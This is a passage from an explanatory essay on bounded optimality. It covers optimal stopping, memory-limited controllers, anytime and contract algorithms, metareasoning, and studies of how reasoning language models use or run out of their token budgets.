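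A cascade goes further, because it uses each model's answer to decide whether to run the next model. Dekoninck and colleagues derive an optimal cascade and a combined strategy that can skip models. The combined strategy improved results by up to 14% on a software engineering benchmark. These strategies are optimal only relative to the quality estimates, and the researchers find that accurate estimates matter most in practice.

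A program can also ask a single model the same question several times and keep the best answer. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat this as a problem that the economist Martin Weitzman solved in the 1970s. Suppose each answer's score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the program loses 0.02 for every answer it generates. If the best answer so far scores 0.8, another one has a 20% chance of beating it, by 0.1 on average. The expected gain is 0.02, which equals the deduction, so the optimal program stops at the first answer that scores 0.8 or more. It generates five answers on average, and its average score after deductions is 0.80. A program that always generates the same number of answers does best with six, and averages about 0.74 after deductions.

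Weitzman's rule requires knowing the distribution of scores. Kalayci and colleagues give a program that instead learns the stopping threshold as it runs, by keeping an optimistic estimate of it. For one family of distributions, they prove that the program's expected shortfall is at most about the average score, apart from logarithmic factors and a small chance that the estimate fails. This bound is looser than the one in Theorem 7, but the program starts each question without training examples. In experiments, it matched the quality achieved by generating a fixed number of answers while generating 15 to 35% fewer.

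With several models, Weitzman's policy gives each one an index that reflects its cost and its chance of a very good answer. It queries them from the highest index down and stops when an answer it already has is worth more than the highest remaining index. Belloni, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Online Pandora's Box for Contextual LLM Cascading*, give an algorithm that learns the indices over a stream of T requests, and prove that its total regret against this policy grows roughly as √T. With a hundred times as many requests, the average regret per request therefore falls about tenfold. The proof assumes that the indices depend on the request in a known mathematical form and that conditions stay reasonably stable. Other researchers had already shown that no algorithm can bring its average loss against the optimal policy to zero over time when an adversary chooses the rewards.

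Dynamic programming still works if a program can react to its own progress. *The Right Solver at the Right Time* (2026) concerns a program that computes equilibria of games and can switch between solvers before its computing budget runs out. The paper proves that working upwards from an empty budget can find the best switching policy. Every step uses some of the budget, so the value of each choice depends only on results for smaller budgets, which the method has already computed. Unlike the mail sorter's single list for all letters, this policy can choose differently for each state of the partial solution.

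The running times do not have to be known either. *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* (2023) describes a planner with several search processes, each with a known probability of finishing within any given amount of computation. The planner divides its time among them to maximise the chance that at least one finds a plan before its deadline. If two processes each need 6 seconds and the deadline is at 8, an even split leaves both unfinished, while running one first lets it finish in time. *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* (2024) reports that dynamic programming finds an exact solution to a simplified version of the problem when the deadlines are known, but that the version with uncertain deadlines is NP-hard, so probably no fast general method exists for it.

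### The best use of a small memory

Other proofs limit memory instead of time, and the oldest predates the term "bounded optimality". In 1970 Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover considered a machine with S internal states that watches an endless stream of random data and has to decide which of two distributions produced it. *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (2026) restates their formula for the lowest possible error. For a coin that lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, this error is 1/(1 + 1.5^(S−1)), which is 40% with two states and about 5.5% with eight.

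The machine that achieves this is a counter that moves up on heads and down on tails. At either end of its range, it moves back with only a small probability. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023) explains that this keeps the machine in its end states, where it is least likely to be wrong. A designer can get as close to the lowest error as they like by making this probability smaller.

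Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, prove an exact result for a task that involves tracking. A hidden object starts at a random place on a ring of K positions and moves a random distance at each step. With probability q a sensor reports where the object is, and otherwise it reports only how far the object just moved. The controller has B bits of memory and earns a point whenever it names the right position, with each later step worth γ times the one before. If 2^B divides K, the best B-bit controller falls short of one with unlimited memory by exactly

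γ(1 − q)/(1 − γ) · (1 − 2^B/K)

With 16 positions, 3 bits, q = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, a controller with unlimited memory earns 10 points and the best 3-bit controller earns 7.75. Proving this doesn't require searching through controllers. When a report gives only movement, a 3-bit controller has to answer from that report and one of eight memory states, so it can name at most eight of the 16 equally likely positions. This means no 3-bit controller can be right more than half the time at such steps. Kutay and colleagues construct one that is right half the time, so it must be the best.

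They extend the first half of the argument to many other tasks by finding situations that need different actions but that a controller with little memory can't tell apart. The second half is harder to extend. For general tasks, they give a method for designing controllers and prove a limit on how much those controllers lose, but that limit isn't guaranteed to match the lower bound.

A computer can also search for the proof. In *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025) look for the best policy that fits in a small decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the current state. In their example, a robot crosses a slippery maze. The best policy of any size takes 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree of depth 4, while the best policy that fits in a tree of depth 2 takes 13.3.

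Their program starts with a large set of trees and computes the best policy in a broader class that includes them all. If this policy is no better than the best tree found so far, the program discards the set. Otherwise it checks whether a tree in the set can represent the policy, and if none can, it splits the set and tries again. When no sets are left to search, the best tree found is provably optimal. The method can handle problems with hundreds of thousands of states if a small tree performs well. Tree depth is a greater obstacle than the number of states. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes an earlier solver that usually took longer to prove optimality for deeper trees. At depth 4, it did not improve on a heuristic's trees within two hours in three environments.

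For the tracking controller and the maze robot, unlike the mail sorter, each step affects the next. But their environments don't change while they compute, so neither proof includes a penalty for slow computation. Most of the proofs that do include one concern a single letter, query or planning problem at a time.

Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, considers it infeasible to prove bounded optimality for most interesting agents, because the design problem is itself intractable. He imagines an agent who makes 100 yes-or-no predictions and learns after each one whether she was right. Even if the limits on her computing power are specified exactly, he sees no definite answer to which learning method she should use. He adds that a program with many jobs may be the best for all of them together without being the best for any one of them, since time and memory spent on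 one job are unavailable for the others. Proving that each part would be optimal if it had the whole machine to itself therefore doesn't prove that the program is optimal. Das recommends using the best known program and testing it on realistic problems.

Mary also learns on the job, whereas the learning in Theorem 7 ends before the sorter handles its first letter. Russell and Subramanian left cases like hers open. They suspected that a learning agent on a small machine may have no stable best program and would have to keep rewriting itself as its old program went out of date.

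## What can be promised of an algorithm that may be interrupted?

The mail sorter can guard against an early deadline by running a quick network before a slow one. An anytime algorithm applies the same idea within a single computation. You can stop it at any moment and take its current answer, which tends to improve with time. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced such algorithms in 1988 for planning under time pressure, and Horvitz had developed much the same idea a year earlier under the name "flexible computation". The designer has to show that an answer will be ready at the deadline and establish something about its quality, but doesn't have to prove that the algorithm is the best for its machine.

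López-Ortiz, Angelopoulos and Hamel (2014), in *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving*, give the example of a trading program that prices shares by running long simulations. When a bid price changes, the program has to buy, sell or hold immediately, using the simulation results so far.

A performance profile Q(t) gives the quality of an algorithm's answer after it has run for time t. *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) points out that one generally doesn't know the profile for a particular problem. A designer can run the algorithm on many test problems and average the results, but a single run may do much worse than the average.

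### A route planner that improves its answer

Some anytime algorithms come with a guarantee for every run. *ARA*, by Likhachev, Gordon and Thrun, describes Anytime Repairing A-star, a planner that finds a route quickly and then looks for shorter ones until time runs out. It scores each place it has reached as g + εh, where g is the length of the route so far, h is an estimate of the remaining distance that is never too high, and ε is at least 1. The planner always explores the place with the lowest score next, so a large ε favours places that look close to the goal.

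Suppose a driver wants to go from a village to a city, and every route passes through one of three towns. The planner uses the straight-line distance to the city as h.

| Town | Road from village (km) | Straight line to city (km) | Road to city (km) | Whole route (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 8 | 14 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| C | 2 | 8 | 8 | 10 |

With ε = 3, the towns score 12, 17 and 26. The planner explores A, finds the 14 km route and stops, because neither of the other towns scores below 14. It then lowers ε to 1.5, which changes the scores to 9, 11 and 14, so it also explores B and finds the 12 km route. With ε = 1, the scores are 8, 9 and 10, so it also explores C and finds the shortest route, 10 km. The real planner reuses its earlier work at each stage instead of starting again.

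Each route is at most ε times as long as the shortest one. If the planner stops before it finds the shortest route, that route passes through a town the planner has reached but not explored. The town's score, g + εh, is at most ε(g + h), which is at most ε times the length of the shortest route. The planner stops only when its own route is no longer than any remaining score, so its route is within the same limit.

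A driver who interrupts after the first stage therefore gets a 14 km route and knows that no route is shorter than 14/3 km, or about 4.7 km. This bound is loose, since the route is only 40% longer than the shortest one, but it holds for this map and this run without assumptions about typical maps. The guarantee does not limit how long each stage takes. A driver who interrupts before the first stage ends gets no route, and on a large problem the first stage may be slow. Likhachev's lecture slides show the planner applied to a simulated robot arm with 20 joints and more than 10^26 possible states.

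The map may also change while the planner is working. *Anytime Search in Dynamic Graphs* (Likhachev, Ferguson and colleagues, 2008) extends the method to repair its current route when this happens, and demonstrates it on two physical robots.

### Dividing time among the parts

A system often contains several anytime algorithms that share one processor. A robot might use one program to locate obstacles in a camera image and another to plan a path around them. In *Composing Real-Time Systems*, Russell and Zilberstein (1991) studied how to build systems from such parts.

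Suppose the robot locates the obstacles correctly with probability 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 or 0.85 after one, two, three or four seconds on the camera. If it has located them correctly, the planner finds a safe path with probability 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 or 0.95 after the same times. With five seconds to divide, the best choice is two for the camera and three for the planner, which succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Three for the camera and two for the planner gives 0.56, and four and one gives 0.34.

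The designer finds the best division of time between two parts for every possible total, which gives a single performance profile for the pair. The designer can then treat the pair as one part and combine it with a third. There are about 1.7 trillion ways to divide 100 units of time among ten parts if each gets at least one unit, but if the parts form a chain, the designer can merge them in nine steps and compare fewer than 45,000 divisions.

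Zilberstein and Russell proved in 1996 that merging gives the best division of time when the parts form a tree, with each part sending its output to only one other. The result requires that better input never lead to worse output, and the method is slow unless each part has few inputs. A robot that uses the same processed image to find obstacles and to work out its own position breaks the tree condition. More time on the image helps both branches, so the designer can't divide the time for each branch separately. They also proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely.

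The best way to divide time between the camera and planning a path depends on the total time. If the robot expects five seconds, it spends the first two on the camera, and an interruption at that point leaves it without a path. If it had known it would have only two seconds, it could have spent one on each part and succeeded with probability 0.2. Both parts are interruptible, but together they form a contract algorithm, which must be given its running time at the start.

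### Making a contract algorithm interruptible

Contract algorithms also include methods that fill in a large table and may have nothing useful to return until the important entries are complete, as López-Ortiz and colleagues mention. They add that contract algorithms tend to be easier to build and to prove things about than interruptible ones. It would therefore be convenient to design a contract algorithm first and then make it interruptible.

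Russell and Zilberstein's method is to run the contract algorithm for 1 second, then start it again with 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on, always keeping the result of the longest run that has finished. The runs end after 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 seconds. The worst time to interrupt is just before a run ends, because the machine has spent the time but has no result to show for it. An interruption just before 31 seconds wastes the 16-second run and returns the result of the 8-second run. With advance notice, the algorithm could have used nearly 31 seconds, about 3.9 times as long. In general, the result of the run of length 2^k has to serve until time 2^(k+2) − 1, and

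(2^(k+2) − 1) / 2^k = 4 − 1/2^k

This ratio is always less than 4. It is about 2 immediately after a long run ends, and it averages about 3 over the interval until the next run ends.

The factor of 4 is called the schedule's acceleration ratio. On a machine four times as fast, the interruptible version would always do at least as well as the contract algorithm does with advance notice, provided that a longer contract never gives a worse answer. The factor applies to time, and its effect on quality depends on the algorithm's profile. If the contract algorithm reaches a quality of 0.95 in 60 seconds and 0.90 in 15, the conversion lowers the quality at 60 seconds by at most 0.05. If it reaches only 0.10 in 15 seconds, an interruption at 60 seconds could leave an answer of quality 0.10 instead of 0.95.

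Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing proved in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* (1999) that no schedule on one processor has a ratio below 4. Bernstein and colleagues later gave a proof for any number of processors, which is short when there is only one. Let G_k be the time when run k ends, so that run k lasts G_k − G_(k−1), and assume that each run is longer than the last. If the acceleration ratio is r, then the result of run k is still good enough just before run k + 1 ends, so

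G_(k+1) ≤ r · (G_k − G_(k−1))

Dividing by G_k, and writing p_k for G_(k+1)/G_k, gives

p_k ≤ r · (1 − 1/p_(k−1))

If r is less than 4, p² − rp + r is positive for every p, so the right-hand side is always smaller than p_(k−1). Each p_k is therefore smaller than the one before. Since they can't fall below 1, they must approach some limit p that satisfies p ≤ r(1 − 1/p), but no such number exists. When r is exactly 4, the only solution is p = 2, which corresponds to doubling.

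Bernstein and colleagues prove that the lowest possible ratio with m processors is (m+1)^((m+1)/m)/m. The ratio is 4 for one processor, 2.6 for two, 1.9 for four and 1.06 for a hundred, so extra processors can remove most of the slowdown caused by not knowing the deadline. The researchers' schedule assigns runs to the processors in turn and makes each run (m+1)^(1/m) times as long as the previous one. With two processors, the runs last 1, 1.7, 3, 5.2 and 9 seconds.

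The best ratio is higher if the user may ask about any of several problems. López-Ortiz and colleagues prove that it is (n/m) · ((m+n)/n)^((m+n)/m) for n problems on m processors. For one processor, this is 6.75 with two problems and about 9.5 with three. Earlier work had proved this only for schedules that take the problems in a fixed rotation.

None of these schedules uses information about when the interruption is likely to come. Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing show how to choose the runs that give the best expected result when the designer knows both the probabilities, as for the mail sorter, and the performance profile. Russell and Subramanian use a similar doubling idea to build programs that are asymptotically bounded-optimal under any form of time pressure.

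### What the user can rely on

To answer on time, the program must also finish its first answer before the earliest possible deadline and be able to stop and return that answer within a known time. Real-time engineers sometimes arrange this by dividing a task into a mandatory part and an optional part, a method called imprecise computation.

The quality of the answer is a separate matter. An average performance profile supports a statement such as "after two seconds, the answer is right 80% of the time", which holds only for problems like those in the tests. The route planner's bound applies to every run, but the designer has to find a bound that the algorithm can calculate without knowing the optimum. The factor of 4 also applies to every run, but it is relative to the contract algorithm from which the interruptible one is built, so the interruptible algorithm will be poor if the contract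 algorithm is.

An anytime algorithm isn't necessarily bounded-optimal, because a different algorithm might give better answers at every moment. When nobody else sets the deadline, the program has to decide when to stop.

### Language models that run out of tokens

Reasoning models are language models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Each token they write, which is a word or piece of a word, takes time and costs money, so operators often set a token limit, which works like a deadline. The question is whether a reasoning model behaves like an anytime algorithm when it reaches the limit.

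Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested this on mathematics and programming problems. They let a model finish its reasoning, then cut it off after 10%, 30% and so on up to 90% of its length and made the model answer. Accuracy mostly rose with later cuts, as it should for an anytime algorithm. But one model, Magistral, did slightly better on some tasks when interrupted late than when it finished.

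The interruptions didn't reliably produce a prompt answer, though. After an early cut on a hard problem, the final answer was sometimes ten times as long as usual because the model went on reasoning inside it, often in code comments when the task was programming. Demanding the answer in a fixed format shortened the answers to mathematics problems but made them less accurate. Wei, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Spinning Wheels*, also found that shorter reasoning was followed by longer answers over part of the range. A token count that covers only the reasoning can therefore badly understate how long a user waits.

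Wu and colleagues found that, when asked to hurry, some models stopped reasoning almost at once, which the researchers call "panic", and accuracy on hard problems fell by up to 30%. The researchers also corrected details of the problem while the model was reasoning, much as the route planner's map might change. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late, often because the model treated it as doubtful. On easier mathematics problems, adding a note that the user had confirmed the correction eliminated the drop. Most of this evidence comes from open models, since the interfaces of closed models don't let outsiders interrupt the reasoning.

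When the reasoning and the answer share one limit, the reasoning can use up all the tokens. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, gave an 8-billion-parameter model 1,319 school mathematics problems with a limit of 512 tokens. With reasoning switched on it got 56.9% right, and with reasoning switched off 93.1%. It finished its reasoning on 37.4% of the problems and got 99.0% of those right, against 31.8% of the rest, so its overall score was

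0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%

The finished problems were probably easier on the whole, so the gap between 99.0% and 31.8% overstates the harm done by the cut itself. The comparison with direct answers doesn't have this weakness, because it uses the same problems. A 27-billion-parameter model did even worse with reasoning on, scoring 18.4% against 95.5% for direct answers, because it reasoned at greater length and almost never finished. Under this deadline, the program that reasoned less did better with both models.

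Nie and colleagues recover part of the loss by reserving separate tokens for the answer. Their program first prompts the model for a direct answer. If the model doesn't complete one within a small limit, the program lets it reason and then passes the reasoning, finished or not, to a second step that only writes the answer. On harder mathematics problems, with up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning, this scored 74.0%, compared with 71.0% for ordinary reasoning, where the reasoning and answer shared a limit of that size.

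*Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) found large differences in how well four models from major developers performed with fewer tokens. With half its usual number of tokens, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 17% of the problems right when it reasoned and 53% when it answered directly. Grok 4.1 still got 80 to 90% right with 30% of its usual tokens. Su and colleagues conclude that incomplete reasoning misleads some models. Nie's experiment suggests that at least part of the effect has a simpler cause, that the model had no tokens left for its answer.

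More reasoning can also make an answer worse. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) repeatedly made a small model continue after it had finished. As its average reasoning grew from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens, its accuracy fell steadily. In one case it reached the right answer, confirmed it through two restarts and abandoned it on the next. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) reports that a model given only the first quarter of its reasoning still gave nearly half of its originally correct answers, and corrected some that it had got wrong with the full reasoning.

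*Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring anytime behaviour with an "Anytime Index", based on the area under a curve of quality against tokens. The curve shows the best score so far at each budget, so it can't go down, although the scores themselves did for some models. Across three benchmarks, GPT-oss-120B averaged 44.4 over all budgets but only 37.7 at the largest, so its score must have fallen at some point. A user who interrupts late gets the later answer even if an earlier one was better, unless the system can tell which is better.

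Several methods improve the answers without guaranteeing any one of them. Zhang and colleagues added pairs of better and worse reasoning of the same length to the prompt, which raised GPT-oss-120B's score at the largest budget to 62.6. *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes training a model with random budgets, much as the mail sorter's designer plans for random deadlines. This model beat one with standard training at every budget. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) uses a separate model to read the unfinished reasoning and answer a multiple-choice question. At 1,500 tokens, this was 4.1 percentage points more accurate than forcing an answer from the original model. Given only the question, the separate model averaged 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for answers forced after 500 tokens of reasoning.

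The software around a language model can guarantee that some answer arrives on time. It can request a direct answer first, store it, and return it if the longer reasoning doesn't finish. If both answers finish, the software has to choose between them. A route planner can keep the shorter of two routes, and a programming system can test two versions of a function and keep the better one. The choice is harder when nobody can check the answers before the deadline, because the designer has only the average accuracy at each budget, measured on other questions.

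## Can an agent choose well how much to think?

A program that must decide when to stop computing can usually also choose which computations to perform. A chess program can examine one line of play or another, and a robot can spend its next second processing camera images or planning its path. Metareasoning is reasoning about which computations to perform and when to stop and act.

Russell and Wefald proposed in 1991 that a program should choose how much to think based on the value of each computation, which is the expected gain in decision quality minus the computation's cost. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to J. E. Matheson, who in 1968 borrowed it from the theory of what information is worth to a decision maker.

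### Two small decisions

Suppose action A is worth 0.5 for certain, while action B is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability. A computation that costs 0.1 would reveal what B is worth. Half the time the agent would find that B is worth 1 and take it, and half the time it would take A and get 0.5, so its expected reward after the computation is 0.75. Without the computation it is 0.5. The value of the computation is therefore

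0.75 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.15

and the agent should think before it acts. The computation is worth something only because it can change the decision. If A were worth 1, the agent would take A whatever it found out about B, and the value would be −0.1.

Now let B depend on two unknown bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. B is worth 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match (exclusive-or). Computing a bit reduces the agent's payoff by 0.1. The agent learns nothing about B from computing only one bit, because the other bit is still as likely to match as to differ, so the net value of computing either bit alone is −0.1. Computing both reveals B and has a net value of 0.75 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.05. An agent that evaluates each computation as if it were the last therefore computes neither bit, although it would do better to compute both.

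Russell and Wefald's definition avoids this mistake in principle. As stated in *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017), it assumes that the agent continues optimally after the computation, which makes the first bit worth 0.05. But to calculate that number, the agent has to consider everything it might go on to compute. Looking one step ahead is an approximation that takes less computation.

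The approximation also fails in a less artificial example. Callaway and colleagues describe an emergency manager who uses slow weather simulations to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Evacuating a city carries a loss of 1, and failing to evacuate a city that is badly hit carries a loss of 20, so evacuation is better when the probability of a bad hit is above 5%. In their model, this probability starts at 10% for each city. One simulation without serious damage lowers it to exactly 5%, where the two choices are equally good, and one with serious damage raises it to 55%. A single simulation therefore can't improve the decision. But two simulations without serious damage lower the probability to 3.3%, which makes it better not to evacuate. A manager who runs a second simulation whenever the first shows no serious damage reduces the average loss by 0.285 per city, before counting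 the time the simulations take.

### Deliberation as a decision process

An agent can plan its thinking as it would plan a series of actions. In a metalevel decision process, the state is the agent's current beliefs, and the agent can either perform a computation or stop. Each computation gives a negative reward and changes the agent's beliefs with known probabilities. Stopping gives a reward equal to the expected value of the action that currently looks best. The policy with the highest expected total reward specifies both what to compute and when to stop.

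In the exclusive-or case, we can find the optimal policy by working backwards. If the agent knows one bit, computing the other has an expected value of 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65, which is better than stopping at 0.5. Computing a bit at the start therefore has an expected value of 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55, which is also better than stopping, so the optimal policy computes both bits.

Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step rule computes something, the optimal policy does too. If computing once and then stopping is better than stopping now, stopping now can't be optimal. The one-step rule can therefore stop too early but never too late. They also prove that stopping is optimal if the one-step rule would stop now and in every belief state that more computation could lead to. The exclusive-or case doesn't meet this condition, because once the agent knows one bit, the rule would compute the other.

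The one-step rule gives a modest guarantee that an agent following it does at least as well on average as one that acts at once. This is because each computation the agent performs raises the expected reward by more than the penalty for computing. The guarantee assumes that the agent is right about what its computations may reveal and that applying the rule takes no time or other resources.

An optimal stopping rule limits the average number of computations but may have no longest running time. The expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the utility deducted for each computation. In both small decisions above, learning B with no deduction would be worth 0.25, so the limit is 0.25/0.1 = 2.5. Hay and colleagues give the example of an action that succeeds half the time and another that succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal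 probability. The agent can simulate the second action as often as it likes. If 0.006 is deducted for each simulation, the optimal policy continues until the successes are two ahead of the failures or two behind. After two simulations, successes and failures are equal with probability 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9, and the agent is back where it started. It needs 3.6 simulations on average, but about one run in 3,300 is still going after 20, and no number of simulations is certain to be enough.

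If the second action's success rate is instead equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, the optimal policy runs at most 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, where c is the utility lost per simulation. When c is 0.001, the limit is 247. Each new result moves the estimate less than the one before, so eventually another simulation could not gain as much utility as it uses up.

Ranking computations separately doesn't generally work. Weitzman's policy for querying several language models does this by giving each model an index that doesn't depend on the others. In an example from Hay and colleagues, one action is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and a second is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with equal chances. The agent can examine either action, which subtracts 0.2 from its total, and a third action has a known value. If the third is worth 0, the agent should examine the first action first, which gives an expected total of 1.05,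 compared with 1.01 for starting with the second. If the third is worth 1, it should start with the second, which gives 1.20, compared with 1.14 for starting with the first. An index that ignores the other actions can't produce this reversal, because only the third action's value has changed. Weitzman's setting differs in that the program can use a model's answer only after querying the model, whereas this agent may take an action it hasn't examined.

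Hay and colleagues propose a compromise called the blinkered policy, which considers any number of further computations, but only about one action at a time. It would solve the exclusive-or case, because both bits concern B. If each computation bears on only one action, the designer can work out the policy separately for each action. The researchers modified a Go program to stop simulating a move when further simulations could add little, and to save the remaining simulations for later moves. On a small board with 10,000 simulations per move, this version won 64% of its games against the original.

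Exact solutions soon become too slow as problems grow. Callaway and colleagues could solve a planning problem with two or three levels of choices, but estimated that larger ones would take well over six hours. They therefore trained a controller to estimate the value of each computation. If thinking never makes decisions worse on average, the gain from a computation lies between the gain if the agent stops right after it and the gain from knowing everything. The controller takes a weighted mix of such quantities and subtracts a penalty for computing, and training adjusts the weights. Where the optimum was known, the controller scored 99.1% of it when choosing among options and 98.4% when planning. When choosing among options, the optimal policy averaged 0.66, the one-step rule 0.60 and thinking for as long as possible 0.20. These are test results, and no theorem limits how far the controller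 may fall short on problems too large to solve.

### Who decides how long to decide?

Working out that the first computation was worth 0.15 was also a computation. If the time it takes lowers utility by 0.05, the net gain falls to 0.10. If it lowers utility by 0.2, the agent would have done better to act at once. The agent could estimate in advance whether the calculation is worth doing, but that estimate takes time too, as does deciding whether to make it, and so on without end.

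Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, raise this regress as an objection to metareasoning. Their own agent draws options at random, favouring those that prior knowledge suggests, and takes the first one that passes a partly random test of being good enough, without optimising its deliberation. One parameter sets how demanding the test is. In a simulation with a million options, the agent found better options under a more demanding test but needed more draws, with diminishing returns. The best setting depends on the resources each draw uses, so someone still has to decide how much searching is worthwhile.

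Russell and Subramanian reply that one should optimise the program, because "it is over programs that designers have control." A program's score already includes the time it spends on metareasoning, so one with a crude fixed rule may score higher than one that weighs every computation. At run time the machine just executes the code it has, so no regress arises.

This answers the logical objection, since the best program for a machine does as much metareasoning as is worth the time it takes. But the designer still has to find that program. Callaway and colleagues trained the tornado controller beforehand on many simulated decisions, and this training did not count against the 24 hours allowed for the evacuation decisions. Once trained, the controller takes a few milliseconds to choose a simulation, while each simulation lasts between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Even when each choice was counted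 as taking 3.6 seconds, the controller led to better evacuation decisions than dividing the simulations evenly among the cities.

The designer must also decide how long to keep looking for a better controller, and can't settle that question any more conclusively than the agent could. But the designer is in an easier position, with no emergency, time to test, and the chance to spread the computing time over many uses. A thousand hours of computing averages 3.6 seconds per decision if the controller makes a million decisions. The reply therefore works best for agents that face the same kind of problem repeatedly.

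The designer also has to know how the agent's computations behave. Callaway and colleagues assume that the controller has an exact model of them, and list this assumption among the method's weaknesses. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021) describes a narrower standard, used by Zilberstein, which requires the agent to control a given way of deliberating as well as possible. This leaves the designer less to optimise, though even this problem can be intractable. A program that meets this standard may still perform worse than one that uses a better way of deliberating but controls it only roughly.

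### How language models allocate their reasoning

For a reasoning model, the question is whether another thousand tokens would improve the answer enough to justify them. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can judge this across several problems at once. Each exam had 5, 10 or 20 mathematics problems, with the points for each problem marked and a single token limit for the whole exam. The model could answer in any order, skip problems and return to them. The study covered five small open models and two versions of DeepSeek-V4, with 50 exams of each length.

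The models mostly worked through the exam in order. The table uses rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. Its last two rows show the share of questions on which the open models did substantial work, and how all seven models compared with a fixed rule that gives every question the same number of tokens.

| | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
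| Tokens spent and position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Tokens spent and difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| Tokens spent and points | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |
| Questions seriously attempted | 80% | 61% | 40% |
| Score compared with an equal split | +2.6 | −0.4 | −5.0 |

In one set of ten-question exams, models spent about a third of their tokens on questions they got wrong even when given up to 40,960 tokens for that question alone. When the hardest questions came first and carried the fewest points, the two DeepSeek models still started with the first question, and their scores were 16 to 19 points lower than with an easy-first order. Telling the open models to plan raised the share of questions they attempted in the longest exams from 40% to 54%, but did not make them take more account of the points.

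At 20 questions, all seven models did worse than the equal split, which a designer could program in a line or two. The comparison is imperfect because the equal split also presented each question separately, so the model had no other questions to distract it. The study included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

A model may choose badly because it misjudges what more computation would gain, or because it fails to weigh that gain against the resources used. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates these two errors using a task with an exact solution. A learner predicts labels using a simple family of rules and can pay to consider a richer family. Roughly, it should pay when the gain per round, multiplied by the number of rounds left, exceeds the price plus the value of the best alternative. If the richer rules would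 gain 0.3 per round and 30 rounds remain, the learner should pay up to about 9 minus the value of the best alternative.

Small networks trained on this task learned to expand at nearly the right point, but language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did not. Given only the history, the language models made the same decision every time, even where their own predictions had begun to shift towards the richer rules. When told the gain, most reacted to its size but largely ignored the price. Three models allowed to reason at length weighed the stated gain against the price and the remaining rounds in the right proportions. When these three had to estimate the gain from the history, only one finished its reasoning, and its estimates were useless.

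Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, argue that models have a sense of when to stop but that ordinary sampling hides it. In more than half of the correct responses they examined from three models, the reasoning continued after first reaching the right answer. The extra steps were not necessarily a mistake, because the researchers knew which answer was right, while the model may have had good reason to check. The value of a computation depends on what the agent knows beforehand, just as fire insurance can be worth buying for a house that never burns down.

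Their other evidence is stronger. They generated several lines of reasoning in parallel, kept those the model gave the highest average probability, and stopped when one ended. On 100 mathematics problems, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 84% to 92% and shortened its responses from about 3,400 tokens to 2,600. But the 2,600 tokens include only the response that the search returned. The search developed four candidates at once, so the total computation may well have increased.

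Huang and colleagues then used the search only in training, to supply two of every eight sample responses, so the trained model ran without it. On the full set of 500 problems, the model's accuracy rose from 91.6% to 93.0% while its average response fell from 3,871 tokens to 2,141. As with the tornado controller, the designer did extra work beforehand so that the program would be better at choosing when to stop. Another model used 45% fewer tokens on a harder test but became slightly less accurate.

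Training can also penalize the amount of thinking directly. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, describe a method by De Sabbata and colleagues that rewards a chain of reasoning by how much it raises the log-probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty per token. Suppose 500 tokens of reasoning raise that probability from 0.2 to 0.8, with a penalty of 0.001 per token. The reward is ln(0.8/0.2) − 0.5, or about 0.89. If the same 500 tokens raise the probability from 0.9 to 0.95, the reward is about −0.45. Models trained this way reason briefly on easy problems and longer on hard ones. Calculating the reward requires the correct answer, so it can be done in training but not when the model is working on a new problem.

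Other researchers leave the reasoning model unchanged and add a separate controller. In *MetaCtrl*, Wen, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to read another model's reasoning at paragraph breaks and instruct it to continue, be brief, skip ahead or conclude. With a 7-billion-parameter reasoner, average accuracy rose by 4.7 percentage points and responses became 53% shorter. With a reasoner not used in training, the same controller raised accuracy by 2.9 points and halved response length. The training reward counts only the reasoner's tokens, so it leaves out the computation used by the controller.

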